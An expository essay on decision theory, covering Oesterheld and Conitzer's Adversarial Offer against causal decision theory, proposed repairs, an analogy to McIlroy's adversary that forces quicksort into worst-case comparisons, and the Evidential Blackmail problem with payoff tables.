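Causal decision theorists accept that their advice can change over time. Before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, they recommend committing to one-boxing, but afterwards they recommend two-boxing. They can explain this change, because the agent can no longer influence the forecast once it is made. EDT's advice changes similarly when both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what is in them. But in the seller's scheme, the prediction is already in place on Monday, and nothing relevant happens between then and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow.

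Philosophers disagree about how much Dutch books prove, so a causal decision theorist could refuse to take them seriously. But some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those and reject this one.

### Whether a coin rescues the buyer

If the buyer can choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, he finds $3 at least half the time and makes at least $0.50 on average. This is a good reply to the original offer, but not a complete defence of CDT.

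A buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because he thinks the better-looking box is worth at least as much as a random one. If he is indifferent, he can follow CDT, break the tie by choosing the box that comes first alphabetically, and still lose. If box 1 always contained an extra cent, he might strictly prefer one of the boxes to the coin.

The seller can also change the rules by watching the buyer and removing the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it. He goes back to choosing a box himself, and loses as before. This scheme is more reliable than leaving both boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss, because a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty will decline the offer. Her ability to see a coin toss, or even to detect someone silently reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", is no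 more far-fetched than her ability to predict choices.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a version in which the buyer becomes harder to predict as he randomises more. If he takes an option with probability x, the predictor foresees that option with probability x⁴. If it foresees that he will buy one box, it puts $3 in the other. If it foresees that he will buy neither, it fills one at random. Otherwise, it makes no prediction and leaves both empty.

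Let the buyer purchase a box with probability p, choosing between the two with a fair coin when he does. His expected profit is

−p + (3/2)p(1 − p)⁴ + (3/16)p⁵.

If he always buys, he loses about 81 cents, and dividing his choices between the boxes differently reduces this loss to 75 cents at best. If he buys only about 5 percent of the time, he makes about a cent per offer. Randomising can therefore be profitable here, but the best policy is to decline almost always, and a buyer who tosses a coin to choose a box does very badly.

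### Whether indecision rescues him

The CDT buyer can't settle on a choice, because each option looks worse once he is about to take it. Neal argues that such instability amounts to mental randomising in Newcomb insurance, and suggests asking whether it also makes the Adversarial Offer impossible to realise.

The buyer's indecision doesn't protect him by itself. At every stage of his deliberation, at least one box seems to be worth $0.50 more than its price, so CDT never recommends declining. He wavers over which box to buy, and he profits only if the seller can't predict which one he will settle on. If he is a deterministic program and she has a copy, she can run it to find out. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to reply that a program she can predict isn't really following CDT, since that would mean no such program could ever follow the theory.

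Indecision can also prevent an agent from learning to decline. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action brings and favours the actions with the highest estimates. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. Suppose a learner nearly always declines and the seller's predictions reflect this. She fills both boxes, so the learner makes $2 whenever it experiments with buying one. It starts to buy more often, she adjusts her predictions, and the boxes it buys are soon mostly empty.

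### Whether anyone could set it up

The seller doesn't need to be right 75 percent of the time. A CDT buyer is sure to purchase a box as long as the prize, X, is more than $2, because he thinks that at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she pays out X with probability 1/2 − ε. She makes a profit when

X < 2/(1 − 2ε).

For any ε above zero, some prize meets both conditions. For example, if she is right 55 percent of the time, she can offer a prize of $2.10 and make an average of 5.5 cents per sale ($1 − 0.45 × $2.10). A CDT buyer would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from every such scheme.

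People are generally predictable to some degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost, or about 62 percent of the rounds that weren't ties. A seller who meets each buyer only once would have less information than a program that sees a series of moves, but she also needs much less accuracy than the program achieved.

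This supports the commenter who thought that extreme cases are relevant to ordinary ones. The same flaw in CDT's reasoning costs the buyer a few cents when the seller is barely better than chance, 25 cents when she is fairly accurate, and more when she predicts perfectly.

The Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists have treated as a case that shows their theory's merits, so it is hard for them to object that CDT isn't meant for such situations. Even if they excluded both problems, we would still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

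### Repairs to CDT

The buyer can avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have recommended on Monday. That plan is to buy nothing on either day, which is better than paying $0.20. But he still buys a box if the seller makes only the original offer, because he then has no earlier chance to form a plan.

Judging plans in this way can also make the theory's recommendation depend on whether the agent faced an irrelevant decision earlier. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. This version of CDT recommends taking one box, because on Thursday CDT would have recommended committing to one-boxing. If he had not had to decide about the peppermint, he would have had no decision to make before Friday, and the theory would recommend taking both boxes. It is also unclear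 what the theory should recommend if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's decision for him.

Another repair lets the buyer use several sets of probabilities at once. Suppose he uses one set that gives box 1 a 0.75 probability of being empty, and another that gives box 2 the same probability. If he judges each option by its lowest expected value across the sets, each box is worth −$0.25, so he declines to buy either. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every set of probabilities.

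This repair also has a drawback. At least one of the seller's boxes is always full, and someone who maximises expected value with a single set of probabilities will always accept at least one of two such bets, but the repaired buyer turns down both. Still, he shows that an agent can avoid the seller's trap without becoming a one-boxer. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to *orthodox* CDT. It does seem to be that for predictable agents, but it doesn't refute every theory that recommends two-boxing.

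### An adversary for sorting programs

Programmers face a similar problem when they choose a sorting method. Quicksort picks one item as a *pivot*, compares the others with it, moves the smaller ones to one side and the larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots usually fall near the middle, sorting n items takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n log n. If nearly every pivot is one of the smallest items left, each pass removes only one or two items, and the total grows with n². According to *Killing Quicksort* (2008), most people treat quicksort as an n log n method because the worst case is exceedingly unlikely if either the data or the choice of pivot is random.

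McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, describes a short program that produces the worst case on purpose. Many versions of quicksort never look at the items themselves, but ask an outside function which of two items is larger. McIlroy's adversary replaces that function and makes up the answers as it goes along:

1. At the start, no item has a value.
2. When quicksort compares two items without values, the adversary gives one of them a value higher than any it has assigned so far. It chooses the likely pivot if it can.
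3. Any item that has a value counts as smaller than any item that doesn't.

The adversary gives the pivot a value early in each pass, and that value turns out to be smaller than almost all the others. Its answers never contradict each other, so it ends up with an ordinary list that would have produced the same answers. Against one manufacturer's quicksort, each pass removed two items, so sorting n items took about n²/4 comparisons, or 1,024 for 64 items.

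Choosing pivots at random doesn't help, because the adversary decides the values after quicksort picks each pivot. If the adversary had to fix the list in advance, random pivots would protect quicksort well, just as a secret coin protects the agent in the spiteful game.

*antiqsort.c*, a copy of McIlroy's program in the OpenBSD operating system's test files, lists how many comparisons several methods needed to sort 4,096 items. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, has a limit on comparisons that is simple to calculate. Merging two sorted lists with m items in total takes at most m − 1 comparisons, whatever the result of each one.

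| Method | Comparisons for 4,096 items |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |
| Merge sort (calculated limit) | At most 45,057 |

An adversary can force any of these methods to make many comparisons. Each comparison has two possible answers, and the adversary can always give the one that leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. Therefore, no comparison-based method can guarantee to sort 4,096 items in fewer than about 43,250 comparisons. Merge sort comes close to that figure. Most of quicksort's eight million comparisons are avoidable, so we can attribute them to quicksort rather than to the adversary.

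The choice of rival algorithm matters here too. McIlroy found that insertion sort, which puts items into their places one at a time, needed only n − 1 comparisons against this adversary, or 4,095 for 4,096 items. That is far fewer than merge sort's limit. But the adversary was targeting quicksort, and insertion sort would have needed more than eight million comparisons if the items had arrived in its worst order. Merge sort's limit holds even if the adversary targets merge sort.

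*Quicksort killer sequence* (2010) explains that introsort repairs quicksort by switching to heapsort, which has a guaranteed n log n time limit, when quicksort is performing badly. This works only if the programmer has implemented heapsort properly. In the debugging versions of two Microsoft compilers, extra checks made heapsort take quadratic time, so introsort was vulnerable too.

Programmers still have reason to use quicksort. It is usually faster than heapsort, and McIlroy says that implementers couldn't protect it against all inputs without making it much slower. Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on who supplies the data. Likewise, a CDT buyer who never meets anyone able to predict him has no reason to worry about the Adversarial Offer.

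### When refusing to give in changes the predictor's behaviour

Declining the seller's boxes may save a buyer more than $0.25. The seller makes money only if the buyer accepts, and she has to put $3 in each box if she expects him to decline. If she can recognise people who decline, she has no reason to approach them.

EDT avoids the seller's trap but does badly against a different predictor. In *Evidential Blackmail*, a problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a scandal may be about to cost a wealthy AI system a great deal of money. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly from its source code demands payment if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. A system that follows EDT pays when it gets the demand, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal.

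Suppose a scandal has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, and the researcher demands $100 million. A system that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, so it pays $99 million on average. A system that would refuse pays nothing. Paying doesn't make a scandal any less likely, so it achieves nothing. The system that refuses also avoids nearly all the demands, because the researcher wants to be paid, like the extortionist in Armstrong's ransomware example.

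Some predictors don't care about payment. Consider again the blackmailer who demands $100 and can cause his victim a loss of $5,000, and suppose that his predictions are perfect. How much it helps to be someone who would refuse depends on what he wants:

| What the blackmailer wants | Victim who would pay | Victim who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Money, so he writes only to people who would pay | −$100 | $0 |
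| To punish refusal, though he keeps his word if paid | −$100 | −$5,000 |
| To do harm, so he exposes everyone | −$5,100 | −$5,000 |

If every blackmailer wants either money or to punish refusal, it is better on average to be someone who would refuse, as long as less than 2 percent of blackmailers want to punish refusal. Above that share, it is better on average to be someone who would pay.

Against a blackmailer who wants only to do harm, neither policy prevents the exposure. The victim has nothing to offer him and no way to deter him, so we can't judge how well the victim chooses by the $5,000 loss. Only the $100 was avoidable, and a victim who knew what the blackmailer wanted would have kept it.
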